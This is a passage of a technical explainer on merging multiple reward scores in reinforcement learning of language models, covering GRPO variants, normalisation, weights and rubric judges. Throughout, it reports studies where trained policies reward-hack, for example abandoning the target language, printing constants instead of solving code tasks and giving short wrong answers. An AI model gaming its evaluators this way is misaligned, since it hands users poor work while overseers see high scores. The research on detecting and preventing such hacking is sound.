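Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which the 2022 study used. They trained reward models on each set and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, written to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model picked the more helpful of two ordinary responses 68.2% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6%. A model can therefore learn both qualities well on average and still make poor trade-offs when they conflict.

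To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide where the training comparisons conflict. In one version, the response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the combined data, so the conflict was detectable even though no label revealed it. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best version, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary combined model. These figures describe how the reward models ranked responses; the researchers did not train a chatbot on them. Ranking by the low end is also a chosen trade-off, since it favours responses that no group of annotators strongly dislikes.

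## What the weights do when scores are added

Pooling annotators' comparisons hides the trade-off between qualities. Adding separate scores with fixed weights requires the developer to state how much each quality should count, but those weights only partly determine each score's influence on training. Influence also depends on how much the score varies between responses, when the training code rescales it, and how closely it correlates with the other scores. Some compromises between qualities cannot be reached with any choice of weights.

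### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a developer has three finished policies whose average scores for correctness and brevity are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, since none dominates another. If correctness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the two extreme policies always beats the balanced one. A developer who sets equal weights to get balance still gets an extreme policy, and moving w past 0.5 switches the choice from one extreme to the other. If the third policy had scored (0.55, 0.55), it would have had the highest total for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

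On a graph with one score on each axis, the point (0.45, 0.45) lies below the straight line joining the other two points, and (0.55, 0.55) lies above it. If a front is convex, meaning it bulges outward everywhere, each policy on it is best for some choice of weights, but where a front bends inward, no choice of weights makes the policies there best. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions this limit only for completeness, because it was already well known.

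*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) trained agents on small test problems with 11 different weight settings, and the agents still missed solutions in the inward-bending parts of the Pareto front. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks all undominated options instead of a single total, found most of those solutions.

Non-linear rules can select the balanced policy. The Chebyshev rule, for example, judges a policy by its largest shortfall from a target on any score. With a target of 1 for both scores, the three policies' largest shortfalls are 1, 1 and 0.55, so the rule selects the balanced policy. Learning with such a rule is difficult. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as the reward now plus the value of what follows, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out that non-linear totals do not add up in this way. In the 2025 comparison,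 the agents that used the Chebyshev rule also left large gaps in the front and lost some solutions they had found earlier. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried non-linear rules in PPO and found noise that clipping could not control.

The objection to weighted sums is weaker when policies can be random. A policy that chooses between the two extremes with equal probability averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the balanced policy on both scores. Allowing such mixtures removes the inward curves in the Pareto front, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can then reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Language models sample their responses, so they can act as such mixtures.

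However, the coin-tossing policy never writes an answer that is both right and short. A user who would rather have a fairly accurate, fairly short answer every time doesn't benefit from the better average. The weighted sum also gives the mixture no advantage. At equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of them total 0.5, so training could end at any of them. Similarly, if a model can give three responses to a prompt, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), no weighted sum gives the balanced response the highest reward.

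### Scores that vary more count for more

A score out of 100 will dominate a score out of 1 unless the weights correct for the difference in scale. But an evaluator's possible range matters less than how much its scores vary between responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a score that is the same for every response in the group has no effect, however large its weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each score. If the scores are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between score i and the advantage is

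σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that score and σ is the standard deviation of the total. In their example, two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Both scores have a weight of 1, but the advantage is almost a copy of the second. MO-GRPO divides each score by its own standard deviation within the group before adding, which raises the first correlation and lowers the second until both are 0.71.

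This was tested on English-to-Japanese translation with two scores. BLEURT, a learned metric, measured translation accuracy, and jReadability measured how easy the Japanese was to read. A separate language-model judge, not used in training, compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Policy | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
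|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by σ | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it simplified the English sentence instead of translating it, which earned 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. In translation to Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

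This is reward hacking, but the weights were not the only cause. The readability evaluators gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that was not in Chinese, the rate of such output fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. The win rates were then close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Normalising the scores mainly limited the damage from a faulty evaluator. GRPO was not always harmful. In the Japanese task, its win rates with two other base models were 66.0% and 53.0%, though MO-GRPO did better with both.

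Ichihara and colleagues also tried rescaling with a fixed mean and variance for each score, estimated once on older translation data, instead of recalculating them within each group. This prevented the hacking almost as well, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than constant recalculation. However, fixed estimates can become wrong when the type of text changes.

An evaluator's scores can also vary widely because of noise. In another test, an agent chose among 50 actions, and three evaluators measured roughly the same underlying quality with very different amounts of noise. GRPO gave the noisiest evaluator the most influence and learned more slowly than MO-GRPO.

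Giving scores equal influence is itself a choice about how to trade them off. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, plus a score for staying close to a reference length. With a Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which equalises the scores' influence, left them almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both scores matter equally, but a developer willing to accept somewhat longer answers in return for better ones would disagree. The researchers also warn that equal weighting may be wrong for qualities of unequal importance, such as safety and style.

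### Adding before or after normalising

Liu and colleagues start the same way in GDPO, normalising each score within the group and then adding the results. To see what this changes, suppose a group has four responses, of which one is right but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long.

| Response | Correctness, brevity | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
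| Right but long | (1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Wrong but short | (0, 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong but short | (0, 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong and long | (0, 0) | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding the scores before normalising them gives totals of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the first three responses all get 0.25/0.43, or 0.58. Normalising first treats each column separately. Only one response in four is correct, so a correct response scores 1.73 and a wrong one scores −0.58. Half the responses are short, so a short response scores 1 and a long one scores −1. The correct but long response then gets 1.73 − 1, or 0.73, and each short but wrong one gets 1 − 0.58, or 0.42, because the rarer success now counts for more.

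The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that passes. It is largest when half the group passes and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Normalising divides by the standard deviation, so it also magnifies rare failures. In a group of 16, a score that either one or 15 responses pass gets about twice the weight of a score that eight pass. If all 16 pass, the score adds nothing to the total.

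Normalising each score before adding them doesn't always separate responses that would tie if the scores were added first. In the earlier group of (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), both scores have the same spread, so the first two responses still tie at zero.

Several researchers see the ties as a loss of information. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call the problem profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer and a wrong but well-formatted one get the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, argues more generally that adding first cannot distinguish any two responses with the same weighted sum, while normalising first usually can. But if the developer meant the two answers to count as equally good, as equal weights imply,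 the tie is correct and normalising first departs from the stated trade-off.

Liu and colleagues also point out that GRPO can lose information even when responses in a group don't tie. If one response passes one test and another fails both, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If the first response passes both tests instead, the advantages stay the same, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is twice as large. GDPO gives +2 and −2 in the second case, so passing both tests has a stronger effect on training. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable as developers add more scores. Without this rescaling, some training runs failed to converge.

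Another of Liu and colleagues' examples does not work as they describe. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The sums are all equal, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. They expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages, but the two sets of scores are exact opposites with the same spread, so they still cancel after normalisation unless the tests have different weights.

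#### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues compared the methods by training small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as a weather service. One score, either 0 or 1, showed whether the output had the required structure. The other, from −3 to 3, measured how well the tool names and parameters matched the right answer. Training lasted 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. The table shows each method's average over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

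| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though by less than one percentage point for format in the larger model. The comparison doesn't show why, because GDPO both separates some tied responses and removes the difference in scale between a score that spans six points and one that spans one. According to the arithmetic in *MO-GRPO*, removing the difference in scale would by itself increase the influence of the format score.

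Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without division by σ, because some later methods omit this step and omitting it slightly increases the number of distinct advantages. The model learned to choose tools about as well as under ordinary GRPO but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. They attribute the failure to unstable training.

Differences in scale between prompts offer another possible explanation. Suppose half the responses to one prompt have the right format and all are equally correct, while the responses to a second prompt all have the same format, but half score 3 for correctness and half score −3. Dividing by σ gives both prompts advantages of +1 and −1. Without the division, the first prompt's advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the second's are +3 and −3, six times as large. The balance between scores within each prompt is the same in both cases.

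*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines this divisor. The variance of the total is the sum of every score's variance plus the covariances between them, so one score with a large scale can account for almost all of it. In the paper's example with three scores, one accounts for 91% of the total variance. The method replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations and leaves the weighted sum in the numerator unchanged.

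Hu and colleagues also ran an independent comparison of GRPO and GDPO, training four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven scores for code, including whether it ran, passed all tests and was fast. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of problems solved differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between the two methods for the three smaller models. The largest model solved 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Normalising first therefore had only a small advantage in that setting.

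Normalising each score separately seems to matter more when the scores are of very different kinds. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate many tokens at once. They scored correctness as either −1 or 1 and speed on a finer scale. They report that when the raw scores were added, the coarse correctness score often outweighed the differences in speed. Removing the separate normalisation made training noisier and slower, and lowered its peak reward.

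### GDPO as a weighted sum with changing weights

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, proved that GDPO is still a weighted sum, provided the means and standard deviations are treated as constants during each update. For a prompt x, the weight on score k is

wₖ / σₖ(x)

where wₖ is the stated weight and σₖ(x) is the score's standard deviation among the responses to that prompt. In the four-response group, stated weights of 1 and 1 become 1/0.43 for correctness and 1/0.5 for brevity, or 2.31 and 2. Applying these to the raw scores gives totals of 2.31, 2, 2 and 0, and subtracting their mean gives the advantages in the table.

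So GDPO has the same limitation as any weighted sum. If the responses to a prompt include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), one of the first two still gets the highest advantage of the three. But the developer no longer fully controls the trade-off between scores. The developer chooses wₖ, while σₖ(x) depends on the responses the policy wrote, so the effective weights differ between prompts and shift during training.

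With pass-or-fail scores and four responses per prompt, the shift is small, because a score that varies at all has one of only two possible spreads. The shift can be larger with continuous scores. Suppose accuracy has a stated weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while length has a stated weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives effective weights of about 3.3 and 10, so length counts three times as much as accuracy instead of less than a third as much. In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, the length score for an otherwise acceptable answer varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76. They suggest that these nearly meaningless differences may have driven part of GDPO's updates.

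### Scores that rise and fall together

Correlation between scores also changes what their weights do. If well-formatted answers are usually accurate, rewarding accuracy also rewards format, and adding a format score counts the shared part twice. To measure this, Olaleye and colleagues split correlated scores into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one original score, and then calculate the weight an ordinary sum gives each component.

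In their runs with two scores, accuracy had a stated weight of 1 and format a stated weight of 0.5. The correlation between the scores averaged about 0.65, so in a plain sum of the normalised scores, those weights act as about 1.11 and 0.81. The distortion grew when they added scores for length and structure. Much of the correlation came from the reward design, which set the secondary scores to zero whenever accuracy was not positive.

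Whether this is an error depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If the developer meant that one point of format is worth half a point of accuracy, adding the raw scores expresses that trade-off exactly, and the overlap needs no correction. If the developer meant 0.5 to be the influence of format apart from anything it shares with accuracy, the plain sum gives format too much influence.

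Their method, WAS-PO, follows the second reading and removes the correlation before adding. This can go badly wrong. Because the accuracy score already carries much of the format score's variation, the method reduces the weight on format to compensate. If the two scores overlap enough, the weight has to fall below zero, and training then penalises good format. For stated weights a and b, with a larger than b, this happens to the lighter score when the correlation exceeds

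2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55.

Olaleye and colleagues saw the reversal in training on school-level maths problems. An answer scored 1 for accuracy if it was correct, and 1 for format only if it was correct and presented the result in the requested form. Early in training, almost every correct answer had the right form, so the correlation between the two scores was about 0.98. At that correlation, the weights on the normalised scores are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer in the wrong form gets the largest advantage.

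The average format score fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both scores reached 0.86. Both evaluators checked their own criteria correctly, but the policy could abandon the requested form without lowering its accuracy score, because the accuracy checker accepted the last number in the text when it found no marked answer. As fewer answers had the right form, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. The negative weight remained after the condition that caused it had gone, because the method used a slow-moving average of past correlations.

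A negative weight does not always have such a large effect. WAS-PO also put negative weights on length or structure in the tool-calling runs with three and four scores, but none of those runs collapsed. The table compares average training reward with accuracy on held-out prompts.

| Number of scores | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
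| Two | Held-out accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| Three | Held-out accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| Four | Held-out accuracy | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four scores, WAS-PO earned the most reward during training but did not have the highest held-out accuracy, and Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend it for improving accuracy. GDPO clearly beat GRPO in training reward with both three and four scores. In held-out accuracy, it clearly beat GRPO only with three scores, where GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With four scores, held-out accuracy was measured on only two runs of each method. These experiments used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and small batches, so they are weak evidence about which method is best in general. They are better evidence that a policy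 can earn a higher weighted reward without being better.

### Unequal gains between rubric criteria

The same problem arises inside a single evaluator that grades against a rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give a continuous score for each criterion, based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no" under the judge model. The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of responses that don't. A criterion with stated weight wₖ and gain Δₖ affects the expected reward through the product wₖΔₖ.

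A judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and three others each have a gain of 5, all with equal weights, a response that meets only the first will typically beat one that meets the other three. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the measured gains had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

Rescaling every criterion so that all gains are equal can make the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues tried this remedy using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. On one dataset, the share of response groups that the Mistral judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. On another, with the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

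To explain this, they split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts:

difference = base signal + gain imbalance + judge error

The base signal depends on how many more criteria one response meets than the other. The imbalance in gains helps if the better response meets the high-gain criteria and hurts if the worse one does. On the first dataset, the Mistral judge ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance helped and 86.4% when it hurt. Equalising the gains removes this effect but enlarges some errors. An error of one point becomes 0.05 after division by a gain of 20 and 0.5 after division by a gain of 2, so the criteria that the judge distinguishes least well contribute the most noise. Dividing by a small standard deviation, as GDPO does, carries a similar risk.

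Using the stated weights didn't reliably improve accuracy either. One of the datasets assigns a weight of 3 to hard requirements and 1 to soft ones, and the correct ranking in this test used the same weights. But when Fan and colleagues applied them to the judges' scores, accuracy rose in only four of ten settings compared with equal weights, fell in four and stayed the same in two. Weights learned from labelled examples improved accuracy in nine of the ten, but they need labels and can overfit.

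Their own remedy limits extreme scores instead of equalising gains. For each group of responses, it finds a typical low score and a typical high score across all criteria, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer limit. No single criterion can then contribute more than the width of the range to the difference between two responses. With equal weights, this ranked 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points more groups correctly than the raw scores did, for both judges on both datasets.

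They also used the clipped scores as rewards in GRPO, training Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. On WritingBench, a writing test graded by a separate model, the untrained policy scored 43.3. Training on the raw scores raised this to 45.8 and training on the clipped scores to 52.2, averaged over three runs. In the ranking tests, limiting only the high scores worked almost as well as limiting both high and low scores, with 1,004 of 1,964 groups ranked correctly against 1,007. Most of the benefit there came from keeping one very high score from outweighing several unmet criteria.

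## How one evaluator comes to dominate training

A score's influence on an update depends on how much it varies among the policy's responses. Each update changes what the policy writes next, so a small imbalance in influence can grow. Training usually first raises the easiest score, such as brevity or format. Responses that earn it fill more of each group, and responses that earn the harder score become rarer, until the policy has few of them to learn from.

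Yuan and colleagues saw this happen quickly while training a model on maths problems with equally weighted scores for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the other two scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Most samples were now short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which scored 0 for accuracy and 1 each for format and length. The policy had moved to the highest-scoring kind of answer it could already write reliably, but its reward was still far below the maximum of 3, which a correct answer in the same style would have earned.

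The effect of equal weights on accuracy depended on the model. They lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format score rose from 25.6 to 94.4. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started with much lower accuracy, and the same weights raised it from 8.5% to 15.9%.

### When a score rises with the total

Lu and Jiang worked out when an update that raises the merged score also raises an individual one. They start from an idealised update, which makes the average merged score s as high as possible minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy π. The penalty has strength 1/η, so η acts as a step size. The best new policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its merged score:

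π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η s(y))

For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 again gives

π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the average merged score. To find the effect on an individual score r, multiply both sides by r(y) and add over all responses. The average of r changes by

η × average of [r(y) × (s(y) − s̄)] = η × Cov(r, s)

Under their covariance law, an individual score improves if it tends to be high on responses with a high merged score, and worsens if it tends to be low on them. With many prompts, the average of the within-prompt covariances determines whether the score improves or worsens.

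For a weighted sum of correctness c and brevity b, the law becomes

Cov(c, s) = w_c × Var(c) + w_b × Cov(c, b)

The variance term is never negative, so correctness can fall only when correct responses tend to be long and brevity has enough weight. But correctness can stop improving well before that. Take equal weights of 1 and a policy whose responses are never both correct and short. If a share p is correct and a share q is short, the covariance is p(1 − p) − pq, or

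p × (1 − p − q)

which is the share of correct responses times the share that earn nothing. With 10% correct, 20% short and 70% neither, it is 0.07. If short answers spread to 80% and only 10% earn nothing, it drops to 0.01, although correct answers are as common as before and nobody has touched the weights. (GRPO's division by σ softens the drop, to about a fifth instead of a seventh.) Once every response earns one score or the other, they all tie, and correctness has no signal left.

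Lu and Jiang illustrate an actual decline in accuracy with a policy that can write only two responses to a prompt, each scored for correctness, brevity and formatting. One is correct but long and badly formatted, so it scores (1, 0, 0), for a total of 1. The other is wrong but short and well formatted, so it scores (0, 1, 1), for a total of 2. Each update adds η × (2 − 1) to the log-odds of the wrong response, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's. If η is 0.1 and the wrong response starts at 10%, it reaches 50% after 22 updates and 90% after 44. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10% while the average total rises from 1.1 to 1.9. A response that scored (1, 1, 1) would beat both, but training can't reinforce a response the policy never writes.

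### Nine ways of merging three scores

A better merging rule might prevent this, so Lu and Jiang compared nine existing rules and their own. Five of the nine combine the rewards and four combine the gradients. The five include a plain weighted sum, a constraint method and a smoothed Chebyshev rule. They trained three small models on maths problems, using scores for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted a run as showing cross-objective interference if one score improved while another fell from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range.

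Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the score that fell each time. All but one of those 19 runs used a Qwen2.5 model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three scores, the weighted sum caused interference, and the remaining method failed to learn. The larger models differed in the same way when trained with one of the adaptive methods. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base, even though its responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650.

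A fall from the peak could simply reflect unstable training. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each score alone.

| Scores used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.020 | – | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
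| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

The run trained on accuracy alone also declined after its peak, but by less than half as much as the merged run. The merged run still ended far above the untrained model, so interference erased only part of a large gain. Interference did more damage to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. That version started at 0.48, and under every method but one it peaked above 0.5 and then finished between 0.38 and 0.46.

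The conciseness score probably made the effect stronger. It gave a response 1 point for being shorter than the average of all earlier training responses. That average fell as responses shrank, so the score kept rewarding shorter ones. A fixed limit would stop rewarding further cuts once every response met it. On other tasks, the same score shrank programs from 73 tokens to 19, as their pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424, and news summaries from 44 tokens to about four.

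The covariance law predicted some of these declines. On an instruction-following test, the "helpfulness" score counted words, up to 150, so it conflicted with conciseness. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it and conciseness were the only scores to end below their starting values. For maths accuracy, however, almost no prompts had a negative covariance, yet accuracy under the weighted sum fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The gradients did not predict this decline either, since gradients for different scores seldom pointed in opposing directions. Lu and Jiang attribute the law's failures to the fact that it covers only a single small update.

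They also tried to explain why Qwen3 avoided this problem. They derived conditions under which training on a merged score converges well, which are harder to meet when the policy gives very little probability to the best response. That fits with a stronger starting model doing better. But the explanation remains untested, because some terms in the conditions would take too much computation to calculate for a real language model.

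### Reliable shortcuts and uncertain solutions

The covariance law assumes that training can make each response more or less likely on its own. But a network also learns general ways of answering, such as working a problem through or guessing at once, and it picks one before the outcome of the attempt is known. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a model small enough to analyse exactly.

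In their model, the policy chooses among three strategies, which can stand for giving up, guessing briefly and working the problem out. Giving up earns nothing, and a brief guess always earns the brevity score. Two probabilities determine the other outcomes. Compatibility is the chance that a response is both correct and short, and it is the same for a guess and a worked solution. The success rate is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it is not also short. With compatibility 0.1 and success rate 0.9, a worked solution is correct with probability 0.1 + (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.91.

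| Strategy | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Average sum | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess briefly | 0.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Work it out | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The last column assumes the developer really wants 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity. Guessing scores 0.09 higher on the sum, which is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.9), because only brevity is certain.

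Li and colleagues proved that, with sampling noise averaged out, GRPO eventually trains any starting policy to put all its probability on the brief guess. This holds for every merging rule that treats the two scores alike, gives a higher reward for one score than for none, and never lowers the reward when a response gains a score. Compatibility and the success rate only need to be below 1.

Training can look healthy for a long time before one evaluator dominates. Li and colleagues started one calculation with 50% of the probability on giving up, 5% on guessing and 45% on working the problem out. In plain policy gradient, the push on each strategy is its probability times its advantage. The average total reward is about 0.51, so guessing has the larger advantage, 0.59 against 0.50. But the policy works problems out nine times as often as it guesses, so working the problem out gets the larger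 push, 0.225 against 0.030. Both strategies grow at the expense of giving up, and true reward rises. When giving up has almost disappeared, the average total lies between 1.01, the total for working the problem out, and 1.10, the total for guessing. Working the problem out is now below average, and every update moves probability towards guessing. Under GRPO, guessing reached 99% after 10,235 updates. True reward ended at 0.19, although 0.83 was available.

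The theorem describes the long run, which may take very many updates to reach. With a success rate of 0.5 and compatibility of 0.8, one calculation needed about a million. The theorem is also limited as evidence about weighted sums, because it doesn't apply to unequal weights, which are not symmetric. In this example, the brief guess has the highest sum, so training correctly favors it. The fault is in weighting the scores equally when the developer cares nine times as much about correctness. With plain policy gradient, working the problem out is the better strategy whenever the brevity weight is less than 0.9 times the correctness weight.

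It doesn't cover MO-GRPO either, which normalises each score separately. In the calculation above, training with MO-GRPO also ended with the brief guess. With the same starting point but compatibility at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the model kept working problems out under MO-GRPO but still switched to the brief guess under GRPO.

The model may also explain why the covariance law failed to predict the fall in maths accuracy. A policy might guess half the time and work problems out the other half. Across individual responses, correctness has a positive covariance with the sum, about 0.072, because correct guesses get a higher sum than wrong guesses, and correct solutions get a higher sum than failed ones. But if the policy can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed, it can only change how often it uses each strategy. The strategy with the higher average sum has the lower average correctness,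 so the covariance between strategies is negative, about −0.018. Accuracy then falls while the covariance that Lu and Jiang measured stays positive.

### Collapse in mathematics and code

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on language models by pairing correctness with one other score at a time. In mathematics, the other score rewarded either responses under 200 tokens or negative final answers, which were right for only about 5% of the problems. In code, it rewarded programs that finished within either 60 milliseconds or 3 milliseconds, and no correct program could finish within 3. The scores for negative answers and for finishing within 3 milliseconds were deliberately faulty evaluators.

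The table shows the share of unseen problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts. The constraint method and the unequal weights were tried only in mathematics.

| Training | Maths, short | Maths, negative | Code, 60 ms | Code, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
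| Equal sum, no division by σ | 0.212 | 0.039 | 0.391 | 0.075 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Constraint on the second score | 0.222 | 0.040 | – | – |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | – | – |

The policies had found simple tricks. To be brief, they gave an answer of about nine tokens with no working. To be fast, some of their programs printed a constant without reading the input. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, it took up the brevity trick first and then the negative-answer trick, and its accuracy on a single attempt ended below 2%.

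The brevity results are far below those from training on correctness alone but well above the untrained model's. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of its solutions, and any training that made it finish would have helped. The code results are clearer because every merged run ended below the untrained model.

The constraint method provides the best evidence that the harder score loses its signal. It required at least half the responses to earn the second, easier score and adjusted that score's weight to enforce this. Once the policy passed the target, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and after that training rewarded correctness alone. The policy kept giving nine-token answers. A single attempt was right 20.6% of the time and at least one of four was right 22.2% of the time, so the four attempts were nearly always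 the same. When every response in a group is the same guess, they all get the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the easier score was removed too late to change the policy's short answers.

These runs had no KL penalty, but adding one did not solve the problem. The policy still collapsed to short answers with a coefficient of 0.01, and it hardly learned anything with a coefficient of 1.

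### Why a smaller weight may only delay the takeover

On hard prompts, GRPO can undo the effect of giving the easy score less weight, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Consider a group of four wrong answers, one of them short. If brevity has a weight of 1, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a weight of 0.1, they are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. In both cases, the short answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The weight matters only when the group also contains a correct answer.

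Li and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in their model when no response can earn both scores. If worked solutions succeed 90% of the time, any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe. At 50%, the limit is between 0.29 and 0.52 of the correctness weight, depending on the starting policy. At 30%, a policy that already favours guessing keeps guessing even if the brevity weight is a thousandth of the correctness weight. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so one weight has to work for all of them. GRPO without division by σ keeps the stated weight in every group, but the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight must still be below the success rate, which may be a few percent on the hardest problems.

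In real training, giving the second score less weight only sometimes kept it from dominating. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with one score for correctness and another for negativity, and varied the second score's share of the total weight from 10% to 50%. A lower share delayed the second score's dominance, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B avoided this collapse at a 10% share, but not when the second score rewarded brevity instead.

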